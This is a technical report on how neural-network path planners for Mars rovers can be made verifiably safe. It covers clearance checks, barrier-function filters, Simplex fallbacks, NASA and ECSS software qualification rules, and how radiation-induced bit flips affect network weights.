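The saving is greatest when a vehicle passes the same new obstacle repeatedly, as in a mine, which is one of the uses Lv and colleagues have in mind. A planetary rover meets new rocks in almost every metre and seldom passes them again. At top speed Perseverance takes 24 seconds to drive a metre, so a flight computer would have to repair the proof about as fast as a laboratory computer does now. The method also relies on the vehicle's perception system for the new obstacle's position and size, so it cannot help with a rock the cameras missed.

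Statistical limits also weaken on new terrain, because the next drive no longer comes from the same distribution as the test drives. If moving to the new terrain changes the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$, the limit still holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - \varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 95 percent guarantee falls to 85 percent. Engineers can estimate $\varepsilon$ when they have data from both terrains. For a slope like Summerland Trail, where the soil was much looser than route planners expected, engineers would have had to choose $\varepsilon$ before the rover had driven there.

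## Guarantees that come from an independent check

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about a neural network by letting it propose a motion and having a conventional program decide whether the rover may carry it out. The guarantee then depends on the conventional program, which can be simple enough for people to read line by line. In MLNav, for example, the network only re-orders ENav's candidate paths, and the rover never drives a path that has not passed the clearance check, ACE.

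### From ground heights to a worst case

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the check, called ACE, which examines one position and heading at a time. Calculating exactly how the rover would stand there requires simulating six wheels settling on uneven ground, repeating the calculation until it converges. That takes too long on the rover's computer, so ACE calculates limits that the exact answer cannot exceed.

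For each wheel, ACE draws a rectangle on the heightmap large enough to contain the wheel's footprint at any tilt and suspension angle the rover could have there. It then finds the lowest and highest ground in the rectangle, and the wheel must rest at a height between the two.

ACE next uses these ranges to calculate how far each part of the suspension can move. On each side of Perseverance, a bar called the bogie joins the middle and rear wheels, and a larger bar called the rocker joins the bogie to the front wheel. The body hangs between the two rockers. Within the suspension's mechanical limits, its parts reach their extreme positions when each wheel is at the top or bottom of its range. ACE therefore needs to check only the eight combinations of high and low for the three wheels on a side.

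Suppose a simplified rover stands on flat ground with a 20 cm rock in the rectangle of its left front wheel. If each joint sits midway between the parts it connects, the left rocker joint may be up to 10 cm higher than usual, while the right one stays where it is. With the joints 2 metres apart, the body rolls by anything from 0 to

$$\arcsin(0.10/2) \approx 2.9^\circ$$

ACE cannot determine whether the wheel will climb the rock or pass beside it, so it keeps the full range of possible wheel heights and evaluates the rover's position using the worst case in that range.

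The check compares the worst case of four quantities with their limits: the body's tilt, the suspension angles, the height difference within each wheel's rectangle, and the gap under the belly. It calculates the gap from the lowest point the belly could reach and the highest ground anywhere beneath it.

The check uses interval arithmetic, as do the bounds on Bassil's network, and loses precision in the same way. For example, one limit on the bogie's angle assumes that the rear wheel is at the top and the bottom of its range at once. This imprecision makes the check too strict in places but can't make it too lenient.

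### Accuracy, speed and caution

When Otsu and colleagues gave ACE a perfect map in simulation, the true values stayed within its limits in every test. The limits were sometimes far too wide. At one moment, ACE allowed for a pitch of about 10 degrees when the actual pitch was about 1 degree, because a large rock lay in a wheel's rectangle but the wheel missed it.

Maps from real cameras were less accurate. Over 130 metres of driving on slopes in JPL's Mars Yard, the Athena test rover's true state was within the limits in 98.74 percent of samples. The worst errors were 3.2 degrees in pitch and 1.2 cm in belly clearance. The researchers then widened each wheel's height range by a fixed margin at both ends. A margin of 5 mm raised the share to 99.70 percent, 10 mm to 99.95 percent and 15 mm to 100 percent. They tested all three margins on the same 130 metres, so the 100 percent result is weak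 evidence that a 15 mm margin would be enough on further drives.

Engineers also spent 42 days testing ACE on Scarecrow, a rover with nearly the same suspension and wheels as Perseverance. They kept improving the software until the rover could reliably drive about 40 metres through ground with 15 percent rock cover. Its suspension angles still occasionally went outside the predicted limits. To find the cause, the team ran ACE in simulation with exact maps, which produced no violations. Adding simulated camera errors then produced violations of similar size and frequency to those on the rover. ACE's geometric calculations were therefore sound, and most of the violations came from errors in the map, though errors in the angle sensors also contributed.

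One check takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on Perseverance's type of processor, whatever the terrain. A program that simulates how the wheels settle would take longer on rougher ground, where the rover has the least time to spare.

Otsu and colleagues measured how much ACE's caution hurt its performance on 80 flat simulated terrains, 20 for each level of rock cover, with the goal 20 metres away. They compared it with a version of the older, disk-based planner and with an ideal planner that knew exactly how the rover would stand.

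| Rock cover | Older planner | Planner with ACE | Ideal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%: drives that reached the goal | 40% | at least 95% | 100% |
| 10%: extra distance | 33% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 15%: drives that reached the goal | 0 | at least 95% | 100% |
| 15%: extra distance | no completed drives | 12% | about 0 |
| 20%: extra distance | no completed drives | 33% | 3% |

At 20 percent rock cover, the success rate with ACE also dropped sharply. The ideal planner still reached every goal, so safe routes existed, but ACE rejected them because it assumes the worst case.

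### When the network's quality still matters

The argument needs every passing path to be harmless. If the check makes occasional mistakes, the rule that picks the path starts to matter. Suppose that 100 paths pass in a planning cycle and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake. A planner that chooses without regard to these mistakes drives a bad path in 0.1 percent of cycles. A planner that somehow always preferred the bad ones would drive one in

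$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

of cycles, with exactly the same check. MLNav's network learned to predict the check's result, not what would really happen to the rover, so its training gave it no reason to avoid ground that the check wrongly passes. It had no reason to seek out such ground either, and the simulated trials found no safety violations. But with an imperfect check, engineers have to measure whether the new planner is as safe as the old one.

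### Four assumptions behind the check

The guarantee holds only if the heightmap is accurate to within the margin. Because ENav averages the heights in each map cell, a 20 cm spike of rock that fills a quarter of a cell appears as a 5 cm bump. That 15 cm error is ten times the 15 mm margin that was enough for Athena. The map also misses the buried part of a rock, which is how Perseverance damaged its steering motors. Unseen ground is less of a problem, because the driving software does not let the rover put its wheels there.

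The rover's actual position also has to match the expected one. A heading error of 2 degrees puts the rover 3.5 cm off its line after one metre and 21 cm off after six. This matters more for ACE than for the older planner, which kept rocks outside the rover's whole footprint. ACE allows a rock to pass between the wheels, so a small sideways error can bring a wheel onto it. ENav reduces the risk by enlarging the wheel rectangles and replanning after each metre.

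The guarantee holds only if the ground supports the rover. If the wheels sink 8 cm into sand and a rock under the belly does not, a predicted clearance of 25 cm shrinks to 17 cm, below the 20 cm that JPL requires. Otsu and colleagues suggest widening the height ranges, depending on the terrain, to allow for sinkage and slip.

Finally, the software has to be correct, and the network must not be able to interfere with it. If the network returns something other than a number, it could break the sorting of paths. If it overruns its time or memory, it could delay the check or corrupt the check's data. Running the network on a separate computer and testing its output before use would remove most of this risk.

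### Finding a path at all

The check can reject a bad path but can't supply a good one, so it doesn't guarantee that the rover will make progress. If only one path passes and the network ranks it last, the planner has to reject every other path first, which can take minutes. A planner with a shorter time limit would stop without finding a path.

Engineers could cap this loss by taking paths alternately from the network's list and from ENav's original list. If ENav alone would have found its first passing path after $k$ attempts, the combined search finds one after at most $2k$, even if the network is useless. A good network would still save most of the checks.

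This limits the time it takes to find a path, but the path may not lead to the goal. If MLNav's network wrongly rates all the ground ahead as dangerous, the rover may turn back to clear ground behind it and wander until the drive times out. A path can also pass the check but end in a pocket between rocks, from which no further path passes the check.

### Barrier functions

The clearance check suits a planner with a list of paths. A network that steers directly gives one command at a time, and a safety filter has to replace that command if it is unsafe. Many filters use a barrier function, which gives each state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is positive where the rover is safe and negative where it is not. Every command has to satisfy

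$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $h$ can lose at most a tenth of its value at each step. If it starts positive, it never becomes negative, so a rover that starts safe stays safe. When time runs continuously, the rule becomes $\dot h \ge -\kappa h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ sets how quickly $h$ may fall.

Suppose a rock lies at the origin and the rover's centre must stay at least 2 metres from it. If the rover can move in any direction with velocity $(u_x, u_y)$, then

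$$h = x^2 + y^2 - 4, \qquad \dot h = 2(x u_x + y u_y)$$

Let the rover be at (−3, 1), so that $h = 6$, and let $\kappa$ be 0.02 per second. The network commands 4 cm per second along the x-axis, or (0.04, 0). This gives $\dot h = -0.24$, but the rule allows nothing below −0.12, so the filter has to step in. Writing the rule as $A \cdot u \ge c$, with $A = (-6, 2)$ and $c = -0.12$, the smallest correction is

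$$u' = u + \frac{\max(0,\ c - A\cdot u)}{\lVert A \rVert^2}\,A = (0.04,\ 0) + 0.003\,(-6,\ 2) = (0.022,\ 0.006)$$

The filter slows the rover to 2.3 cm per second and turns it about 15 degrees away from the rock. A command that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged.

If the rover approaches the rock head-on from (−3, 0), the correction has no sideways part. The filter slows the rover to 1.7 cm per second, then slows it further as it nears the 2-metre circle, so the rover stays safe but never gets around the rock.

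A real rover cannot slide sideways on command. It moves at speed $v$ in the direction $\theta$ that it faces, so $\dot h = 2v(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)$. The turning rate does not appear in this formula, so the filter can only brake. To let the filter steer as well, designers apply the rule over two or more steps, because a turn now changes the rover's position later.

The rule also needs a model of the ground. If loose soil carries the head-on rover towards the rock at 1 cm per second, the permitted speed at 3 metres falls from 1.7 to 0.7 cm per second. At the edge of the circle, the rover has to reverse at 1 cm per second to stay in place, which may not be possible if its wheels are slipping.

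### Stopping as a fallback

On firm ground, a velocity of zero satisfies the rule for every rock at once, because $\dot h$ is then zero and the limit is zero or negative. A rover that can stop therefore always has a safe command. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, generalizes this idea by combining a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them.

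Let $R$ be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. At each step, the switch predicts the next state $f(x, u, d)$ and chooses

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{net}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{net}}, d) \in R \text{ for every } d \in D \\ u_{\text{trusted}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is again the set of possible disturbances, such as slip. The vehicle never leaves $R$, and the proof needs no facts about the network. Engineers can use reachability analysis to calculate $R$. The switch has to look ahead because once the vehicle is outside $R$, the trusted controller may be unable to save it.

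For a rover, the trusted controller can simply stop. At 92.67 metres per hour, Perseverance's average speed when ENav steers, it moves 2.6 cm per second. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5 and Martian gravity $g$ of 3.71 m/s², a rover with locked wheels would slide

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = \frac{0.0257^2}{2 \times 0.5 \times 3.71} \approx 0.0002 \text{ metres}$$

or about a fifth of a millimetre. Even if the filter reacts half a second late, the rover moves only another 1.3 cm. A car at motorway speed has no such option, which is one reason this kind of guarantee is easier to give for a rover.

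Stopping may not keep a rover safe on loose slopes. On a 20-degree slope, the rover keeps sliding unless the friction coefficient is above tan 20°, or about 0.36. Even if it stops, it may be unable to leave. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple at Purgatory Dune in 2005, and people on Earth needed 39 sols to get it out. Stopping would have kept the wheels from digging deeper, but it would not have freed the rover. A rover that has driven down a sandy slope may also be unable to climb back up, so stopping could leave it stranded if the way ahead is blocked.

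On such ground, $R$ contains only the states from which the rover can stop and later drive away, and nobody can calculate that set without knowing the soil. Mission teams use rules of thumb instead. Bouton and colleagues report that Curiosity's operators limit the rover to slopes below 15 degrees.

### Filters in recent simulations

When several rocks are nearby, a correction that turns the rover away from one may bring it too close to another. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) handles such conflicts by applying the corrections one after another, in an order that respects the designer's priorities. The filter is the last layer of a neural network, so the network trains with the corrections in place.

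In 100 drives by a simulated robot steering around three round obstacles with noisy observations, PoSafeNet never entered an obstacle, though in one version the smallest margin was zero. A plain network drove deep into the obstacles. An older filter, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step and can relax its rules for a penalty, also avoided every obstacle, but took 6.6 seconds to compute a drive, against 0.28 for the fastest PoSafeNet version.

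The proof is the stronger evidence, and it holds if correcting for one obstacle never breaks the rule for another of equal priority. Wong, Xiao and Rus designed the obstacle task to meet this condition. In a camera-based driving task that may not meet it, they describe the safety as only empirical. They also acknowledge that their rules need prior knowledge of the surroundings, which is missing in unstructured places such as Mars.

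Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, use barrier functions to enforce progress as well as safety. Their planner has no neural network. It tries many random variations of the current plan, averages them with more weight on the better ones, and corrects the result with a barrier function. In one simulated rover mission, the rover has to come within 0.5 units of the origin by the end of ten seconds. Part of the barrier function is

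$$9 - \tfrac{7}{8}t - (x^2 + y^2)$$

which stays positive inside a circle that shrinks from a radius of 3 at the start to 0.5 after ten seconds. A rover that never leaves the shrinking circle has to arrive on time. This turns a progress property with a deadline into a safety property that a filter can enforce.

Zhao and colleagues ran four missions 20 times each, with and without limits on the strength of the commands. All the completed trials met their requirements. In one trial with limited commands, the planner found no command that satisfied the rule and reported this instead of moving. That mission therefore succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, although the results table lists 100 percent. In the hardest mission, which had 13 round obstacles, an ordinary planner of the same type always failed, and the best competing method succeeded in 60 percent of trials.

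The paper states that its method does not guarantee perfect safety in theory, because it replaces $h$ with a straight-line approximation. For a single round obstacle, this error is harmless because the true $h$ curves upwards, so the approximation always underestimates it. For the arrival circle, $h$ curves downwards, so the approximation overestimates it and can let the rover fall slightly behind schedule.

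Each rover in these missions is modelled as a point with simple equations of motion, and the soil is left out. The planner took about 18 seconds to compute the hardest ten-second mission on a fast laptop, partly because it updated its commands every hundredth of a second, more often than a rover moving at a few centimetres per second needs.

### Learned certificates and proved ones

Wong, Xiao and Rus wrote their barrier functions as formulas, as did Zhao and colleagues. When shapes are complicated, researchers often train a network to do the safety calculation, and the guarantee then depends on that network's accuracy.

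In *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Liu, Huang and Belta trained a network to predict the clearance between a robot and its surroundings from the robot's position and heading. They used about 3.4 million examples from one map. If the clearance is 10 cm and no point on the robot moves more than 10 cm in a step, the robot cannot hit anything during that step. Computing each step took 14 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, and simulated robots of three shapes got through a maze.

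Here the network's prediction is the safety limit, so an overestimate lets the robot move too far, whereas in MLNav a clearance check follows the network and its mistakes only waste time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict bound on the network's errors, but they report errors below 0.01 at most test positions. If this is the mean squared error they define, the typical error could be as much as 0.1 units, and the robots are less than half a unit long.

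The geometry also relies on an assumption that is not always true. To save time, the method limits the movement of only the point farthest from the robot's reference point and assumes that no other point moves more. If a rectangle 35 cm long and 20 cm wide moves forward 5 cm while turning by 0.2 radians, one front corner moves about 4 cm and the other nearly 8 cm. Both corners are equally far from the centre, so the method may limit the one that moves less.

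In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained one network to guide a robot arm and a second to serve as its barrier function. They tested the barrier conditions at random points and used conformal prediction to conclude, with at least 99 percent confidence, that the conditions hold at 99 percent of points or more. If no test point fails, 459 points are enough for such a claim, since $0.99^{459} < 0.01$.

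This does not mean that 99 percent of motions are safe, because the barrier argument works only if the conditions hold everywhere along the boundary of the safe region. In an area 10 metres square, 1 percent is a square metre, which could lie in the only gap between two rocks, where every drive would cross it. Binny and colleagues contrast their statistical guarantee with an earlier method that gives absolute guarantees. That method requires the motion and the certificates to be polynomials, and it gave no satisfactory result when the human demonstrations passed through an obstacle.

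A neural network used as a safety certificate can still be proved valid. Lv and colleagues, whose method repairs a safety proof around a new obstacle, do this by checking the network on a grid. If the network's output cannot change by more than $L$ per metre, and every point is within $\eta$ metres of a grid point, then a value of $-L\eta$ or less at every grid point guarantees that the output is never positive in between. The proof holds provided that the model of the vehicle is right. As with RoVer-CoRe, each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points, and the test problems are small, such as a swinging pendulum.

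The first new obstacle could take much longer to handle than later ones. For the pendulum, it took 932 seconds, long enough for a rover at Perseverance's average speed to drive 24 metres.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, a safety filter that checks every command. In 200 runs of one problem with three new obstacles, the filter intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds of computing, while repair took 96. The filter succeeded in 97 percent of runs and repair in all of them. But the filter takes only about 2.9 seconds per run, while repair needs nearly all its time before the first run. Repair therefore saves time only after about 33 runs past the same obstacles, far more than a planetary rover would make.

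## What flight qualification would ask of a learned planner

Before software flies, engineers have to show in writing that it does its job and that a fault in it will not end the mission. NASA and Europe's space agencies have detailed rules for doing this with conventional programs such as ENav, but mostly guidance for neural networks. The European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry write common standards through ECSS, whose *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that no space agency has finished its rules for qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own. A team with a learned planner would have to satisfy the ordinary software rules, some of which suit neural networks poorly, and then supply evidence that those rules do not mention.

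### NASA's rules for rover software

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), define six classes of software, from Class A for crewed spaceflight to Class F for office systems. Software that operates an uncrewed rover is normally Class B. A research prototype can start in Class E, which has far fewer requirements, but once a programme agrees to fly it, even just as a test, the developers should raise it to the class that matches its use. A network that ran in the background on Mars without controlling the rover would therefore no longer belong in Class E.

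This edition runs until 8 March 2027, and NASA (2026) is planning for revision E. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance, the work of checking that a project has followed the rules and dealt with the hazards. NASA's online software handbook uses revision B of that standard. The requirements apply to JPL to the extent specified in its contract with NASA.

For Class B software, engineers must record links in both directions between the requirements, hazards, design, code and tests. For ENav's clearance check, they can link the requirement that the belly stay 20 cm above the ground to a calculation, the lines of C that implement it, and the tests of those lines. A reviewer who doubts a line can follow the links back to find out why it is there. Engineers can't trace a trained weight to a particular requirement in this way, because nobody chose its value to satisfy one.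 Changing that weight can also alter the rover's commands in every situation.

NASA's largest missions also need independent verification and validation, in which a separate team examines the software. NASA's facility for this work has its own funding and management, and the project must give it the source code and data it needs. For a network, that would have to include the training examples and the weights, because the team could learn almost nothing about how the network will behave from the code alone.

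For software that is critical to safety or to the mission, NASA requires checks on inputs and outputs and detection of unintended changes to memory. It also requires that no single software event can start an identified hazard. A mistake by a path-ranking network endangers the rover only if the clearance check also fails. If a terrain-scoring network misses a patch of sand, the rover is in danger only if the human drivers miss it too. A network that steers directly can put a wheel on a rock with one bad output, so it would need an independent filter to comply.

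Safety-critical components must meet stricter rules on test coverage and complexity. The project decides which components are safety-critical, and the design can affect that decision. If the design relies on the clearance check to prevent collisions, the stricter rules would clearly apply to the check but might not apply to the network. A project can also request relief from a rule, but it must record the risk and get approval from NASA's technical authorities.

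NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page of the software handbook, states that AI must meet all the requirements of NPR 7150.2. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the responsible authority approves a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk. It also warns that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for such roles. The warning is fair for the whole task of driving a rover, because network verifiers can prove individual properties but nobody has proved that a rover steering from camera images will avoid dangerous ground.

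The same page advises projects to use machine learning only where engineers cannot write explicit rules. The slip model of Chiu and colleagues easily meets this condition, since nobody has a formula that predicts a wheel's grip from a photograph. The case for MLNav is weaker because a hand-written ranking rule had already cut clearance checks by up to 59 percent. A review board could reasonably doubt that the further saving justifies qualifying a network with 32 million weights.

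### Europe's handbook and aviation's draft

The current edition of the ECSS space software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C (ECSS, 2025), treats verification and validation as separate processes. Broadly, verification confirms that each stage of development follows correctly from the one before, and validation confirms that the finished software meets the mission's needs. A network can pass verification and fail validation. For example, engineers may confirm that the flight code exactly reproduces the trained network's outputs, but the rover may still drive into sand if the training examples contained none.

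ECSS wrote its software quality rules for deterministic control programs, and its handbook states that they are not adapted to systems that learn. The handbook's guidance covers all software except Category A, the most critical. A planner whose failure could lose an uncrewed rover would normally be in Category B, one level lower, so the guidance could apply. The handbook recommends placing the learned part inside a "safety cage", conventional software that keeps it away from dangerous states, much as the clearance check does for MLNav.

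Unlike a standard, however, a handbook is advisory and not binding. ECSS (2025) includes a future machine learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, in its chart of space standards, but does not appear to have published the text. ESA has also funded work on verification methods to extend the handbook, but the three test cases in that work are satellite telemetry, vision-based navigation and Earth observation, not rover path planning.

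Aviation has gone further in describing how to develop a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft standard that covers the data, the training and the finished model, with performance requirements set for the whole system. The first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. It also goes no higher than assurance level C. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, so a designer could not use the first issue for a network whose failure alone might destroy an aircraft.

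MLNav's network would fit the draft's limits on learning because it was trained on labelled maps and then kept fixed. The slip model may not, because its first part, DINOv2, learned without labels. JPL's driving network for the ERNEST rover was trained with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The assurance rules are therefore least developed for networks that steer the rover directly, although that role needs them most.

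The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted that month, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The AI specifications proposed by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also leave reinforcement learning for later and cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented them as a proposal.

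### One test that covers every line

For safety-critical code, NASA requires 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software stops the rover if its tilt passes 25 degrees or its slip passes 50 percent. Three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the tilt too high, and one with only the slip too high.

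Bassil's network multiplies, adds and applies the sigmoid function in the same order for every input, so it has no decisions to test. One test therefore runs every line and gives full statement and decision coverage, and MC/DC requires no further tests.

His own worked example, with both inputs at zero, is such a test. The zeros cancel all six sensor weights, so any finite values for those weights would give the same outputs. A programmer could swap two of them, or set all six to a million, and the test would still pass with 100 percent coverage.

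NASA also limits the cyclomatic complexity of each safety-critical component to 15. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, which in a simple program equals the number of decisions plus one. Bassil's calculation scores 1. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units, the score depends on how the programmer writes the code. It is 301 if each unit has its own if-statement, and about 5 if three nested loops reuse one if-statement. It is 1 if the programmer writes out all the arithmetic and uses the processor's built-in maximum instruction. All three versions give the same turn advisories, so the score does not measure how the network behaves.

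NASA's page on AI says that ordinary coverage does not suit neural networks and suggests showing that each component affects the output. In Bassil's network, a tester could set the inputs to 1 and 0.5, change each of the 17 parameters slightly in turn, and confirm that an output changes. But a network can pass this test and still steer a rover into a rock. Verifiers are a better substitute because they cover whole ranges of inputs, though they only work if engineers can express the property being checked as ranges of numbers.

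Conventional tests remain useful for the code around the network. If that code passes heights in centimetres to a network trained on metres, every slope looks a hundred times steeper. Engineers can catch such errors by running thousands of stored inputs through both the flight software and the training computer and comparing the outputs.

A flight network may also depend on other people's software. In 2019, Ono and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite, a general-purpose library, to prepare their networks for a planned space processor. NASA requires projects to test reused and open-source components to the same level as their own code. That rule would presumably also apply to DINOv2, whose 300 million weights were trained on images that no rover project selected.

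### Requirements for data, conditions and error rates

Engineers have to trace each requirement to things they control and can measure, because they cannot trace it to individual weights. To address the hazard of sinking into sand, they might require the network to flag at least 95 percent of the ground where slip would exceed 50 percent, on slopes of up to 20 degrees. They would then need a data requirement, such as a minimum number of training and test examples with that much slip, from separate slopes. Finally, they would link that requirement to a particular version of the dataset, a training run, a file of weights and the test results.

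The data of Chiu and colleagues contain few cases of severe slip, so a project that had to trace its requirements to its training data would find this gap before training the network.

According to the same NASA page, projects should archive and version the datasets and weights as part of the software, and use validation data from outside the training and test sets. Putting each terrain in only one of these sets would avoid the overlap that probably affected MLNav's validation maps. The page also warns that training on simulated data adds the simulator's approximations to the network's own. The safety case for the ERNEST network would have to list as a known error that the soil in its training simulation never changes shape.

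The requirements must also specify the conditions in which the network may operate. Suppose a project defines these conditions by slope, rock cover, soil type, height of the Sun and position error, and divides each into four levels. This gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. By the zero-failure bound, showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each combination takes about 300 drives without a failure, or more than 300,000 in total.

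If each failure depends on at most two conditions, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels. At 300 drives per combination, that is 4,800 drives. But the tests could miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as a low Sun over smooth sand on a steep slope.

The rover also has to detect when it has left the declared conditions. It can measure slope and rock cover from the heightmap, but it often cannot identify the soil until its wheels are on it. To determine whether the soil is within those conditions, it would have to rely on its drivers, a second network with its own error rate, or a slip measurement made after it has entered the sand.

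The last part is the error rate, which NASA's guidance calls a probabilistic acceptance threshold. A feedforward network with fixed weights is neither dynamic nor probabilistic, although NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) describes AI as both. It always gives the same output for the same input on the same computer, so it can meet NASA's requirement for repeatable unit tests. The uncertainty is in which terrain the rover will meet, so a threshold means little unless the project also states where the test terrain came from.

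Changing the network's weights would require repeating part of this work. NASA requires acceptance tests for any uplinked data that affects how the software behaves, and the weights determine nearly everything a network does. A team that retrained the slip model after each year on Mars would have to test each new version before sending it.

### Fast processors and faulty memory

NASA also requires engineers to validate software on the flight computer or on an accurate simulation of it. Perseverance's main processor, the RAD750, resists radiation but runs neural networks very slowly. One pass of MLNav's network would take at least 24 seconds, and one pass of the slip model more than half an hour.

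The rover also carries a commercial Snapdragon processor, which came with the base station for the mission's helicopter. Maimone and colleagues report that it runs more than 20 times as fast as the RAD750. At 20 times the RAD750's speed, MLNav's network would need a little over a second and the slip model at least a minute and a half. MLNav's network might therefore fit between planning steps, but engineers would have to shrink the slip model or run it on specialised hardware.

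NASA has been developing a faster spacecraft processor called HPSC (high performance spacecraft computing). Ono and colleagues noted that the emulator they used instead was much slower than the real chip would be. Their timings, and those measured for MLNav on a Jetson board, would not replace tests on the flight processor.

The Snapdragon also illustrates the risk of commercial hardware. Its memory has no error-correcting code, the extra bits that let a computer find and repair a flipped bit. JPL's engineers first noticed a problem when repeated runs of the rover's localization program on identical data gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. A memory test then found at least 46 weak bits in the chip's 2 gigabytes. These bits cannot reliably hold a 1 and drop to 0 within seconds, and they flip more often when the chip is warm.

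The engineers wrote software that keeps the localization program from using memory pages with known weak bits. The rover accepts a position only if two runs of the program agree, normally to within 10 cm. On sol 1762, in February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory checksum error. The next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted the position. Maimone and colleagues describe this as the first use of an unhardened co-processor in a NASA Mars rover's onboard safety assessment.

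A learned planner could use similar protection. MLNav's network takes up 130 megabytes, about 6 percent of the Snapdragon's memory, so without the quarantine that space would include about three of the 46 weak bits on average. The network's weights stay the same during a drive, so the rover can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all of them, and compare it with a stored value before each pass. If they differ, the rover can reload the weights from a protected copy or return to plain ENav.

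Repeating the calculation protects the temporary values inside the network, which a checksum on the weights does not cover. The checksum is still needed, because a permanently damaged weight would produce the same wrong answer in both runs. The localization program can take minutes because it runs after the rover has finished driving, but a planner has only seconds and may not have time for a third run.

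### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Radiation can flip bits even in healthy memory. A flipped bit changes a number, by an amount that depends on which bit flips. Bassil's claim that networks tolerate cosmic rays instead assumes that a ray destroys a few neurons and the others compensate.

Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent $e$, and 23 give a fraction $m$. The value is

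$$\pm(1+m)\times 2^{\,e-127}$$

The weight 0.52 in Bassil's network equals $1.04 \times 2^{-1}$, so its exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes

$$1.04 \times 2^{127} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{38}$$

Other bits do much less damage:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight 0.52 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.52 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ |
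| Second exponent bit | about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, effectively zero |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.04 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.77 |
| Any of the 18 lowest fraction bits | within 0.008 of 0.52 |

With both sensors reading zero, the huge weight raises the network's first output from 0.83 to about $1.2 \times 10^{38}$. If the flight software limits motor commands to a safe range, the motor controlled by that output runs at its limit, whatever the sensors read. The limit protects the motor, but the rover can no longer steer properly.

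The same flip in the hidden layer does less harm because the sigmoid keeps each hidden value between 0 and 1. Only the eight numbers that feed the outputs directly can produce such an enormous command. Bassil's 17 numbers contain 544 bits, so about 1.5 percent of possible flips (8 of 544) are this dangerous. Engineers who flipped bits at random would usually see little effect and might conclude that Bassil was right. A useful radiation test has to target the highest exponent bits. ReLU units, which most modern networks use, have no upper limit, so they would pass a huge value on to the next layer.

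The weak bits in the Snapdragon cannot cause this failure because they only change from 1 to 0, and the highest exponent bit of any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude is already 0. They could still shrink a weight to almost nothing or make a negative weight positive. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in either direction, so it could cause this failure.

One defence is to store each weight as an 8-bit whole number on a fixed scale. If 127 stands for 1, the weight 0.52 becomes 66. Flipping the highest bit turns 66 into −62, or about −0.49, so a single flip can change a weight by at most about 1. The network also shrinks to a quarter of its size. However, rounding changes the weights slightly, so engineers would have to repeat their tests on the rounded version.

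### An evidence plan for each role

The table below shows how a project might qualify a network for each of the three roles. R marks a requirement in NPR 7150.2D for critical Class B software, G marks guidance from the NASA or ECSS handbooks, and I marks an inference from the evidence on rovers. The numbers are examples, and a real project would set its own. For all three roles, engineers must also trace each hazard to requirements, test on the flight processor or an accurate simulation, and accept new weights only after testing them (R).

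| Step | Scoring terrain | Ranking paths | Steering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The network rates loose sand as firm, and drivers who trust it stop marking sand (I) | The planner runs out of time, or prefers bad paths that the clearance check wrongly passes (I) | One wrong command puts a wheel on a rock or in sand (I) |
| Tests on Earth | 59 high-slip patches on separate slopes, with none missed (I); data from outside the training and test sets (G) | Simulated drives against ENav with the same tree and time limit; deliberately reversed rankings (I) | 4,800 simulated drives across the declared conditions, then a test rover on several soils (I) |
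| Proofs | Scores can add penalties but never reopen ground that ENav or the drivers have closed (I) | The rover drives only paths that have passed the clearance check; alternating with ENav's list limits delay (I) | A filter keeps the modelled rover safe whatever the network commands (I), so no single software event starts a hazard (R) |
| Monitoring in flight | Memory checks (R); predicted against measured slip for every metre (I) | Memory checks (R); clearance checks per cycle; measured tilt against predicted limits (I) | Memory checks (R); number and size of the filter's corrections (I) |
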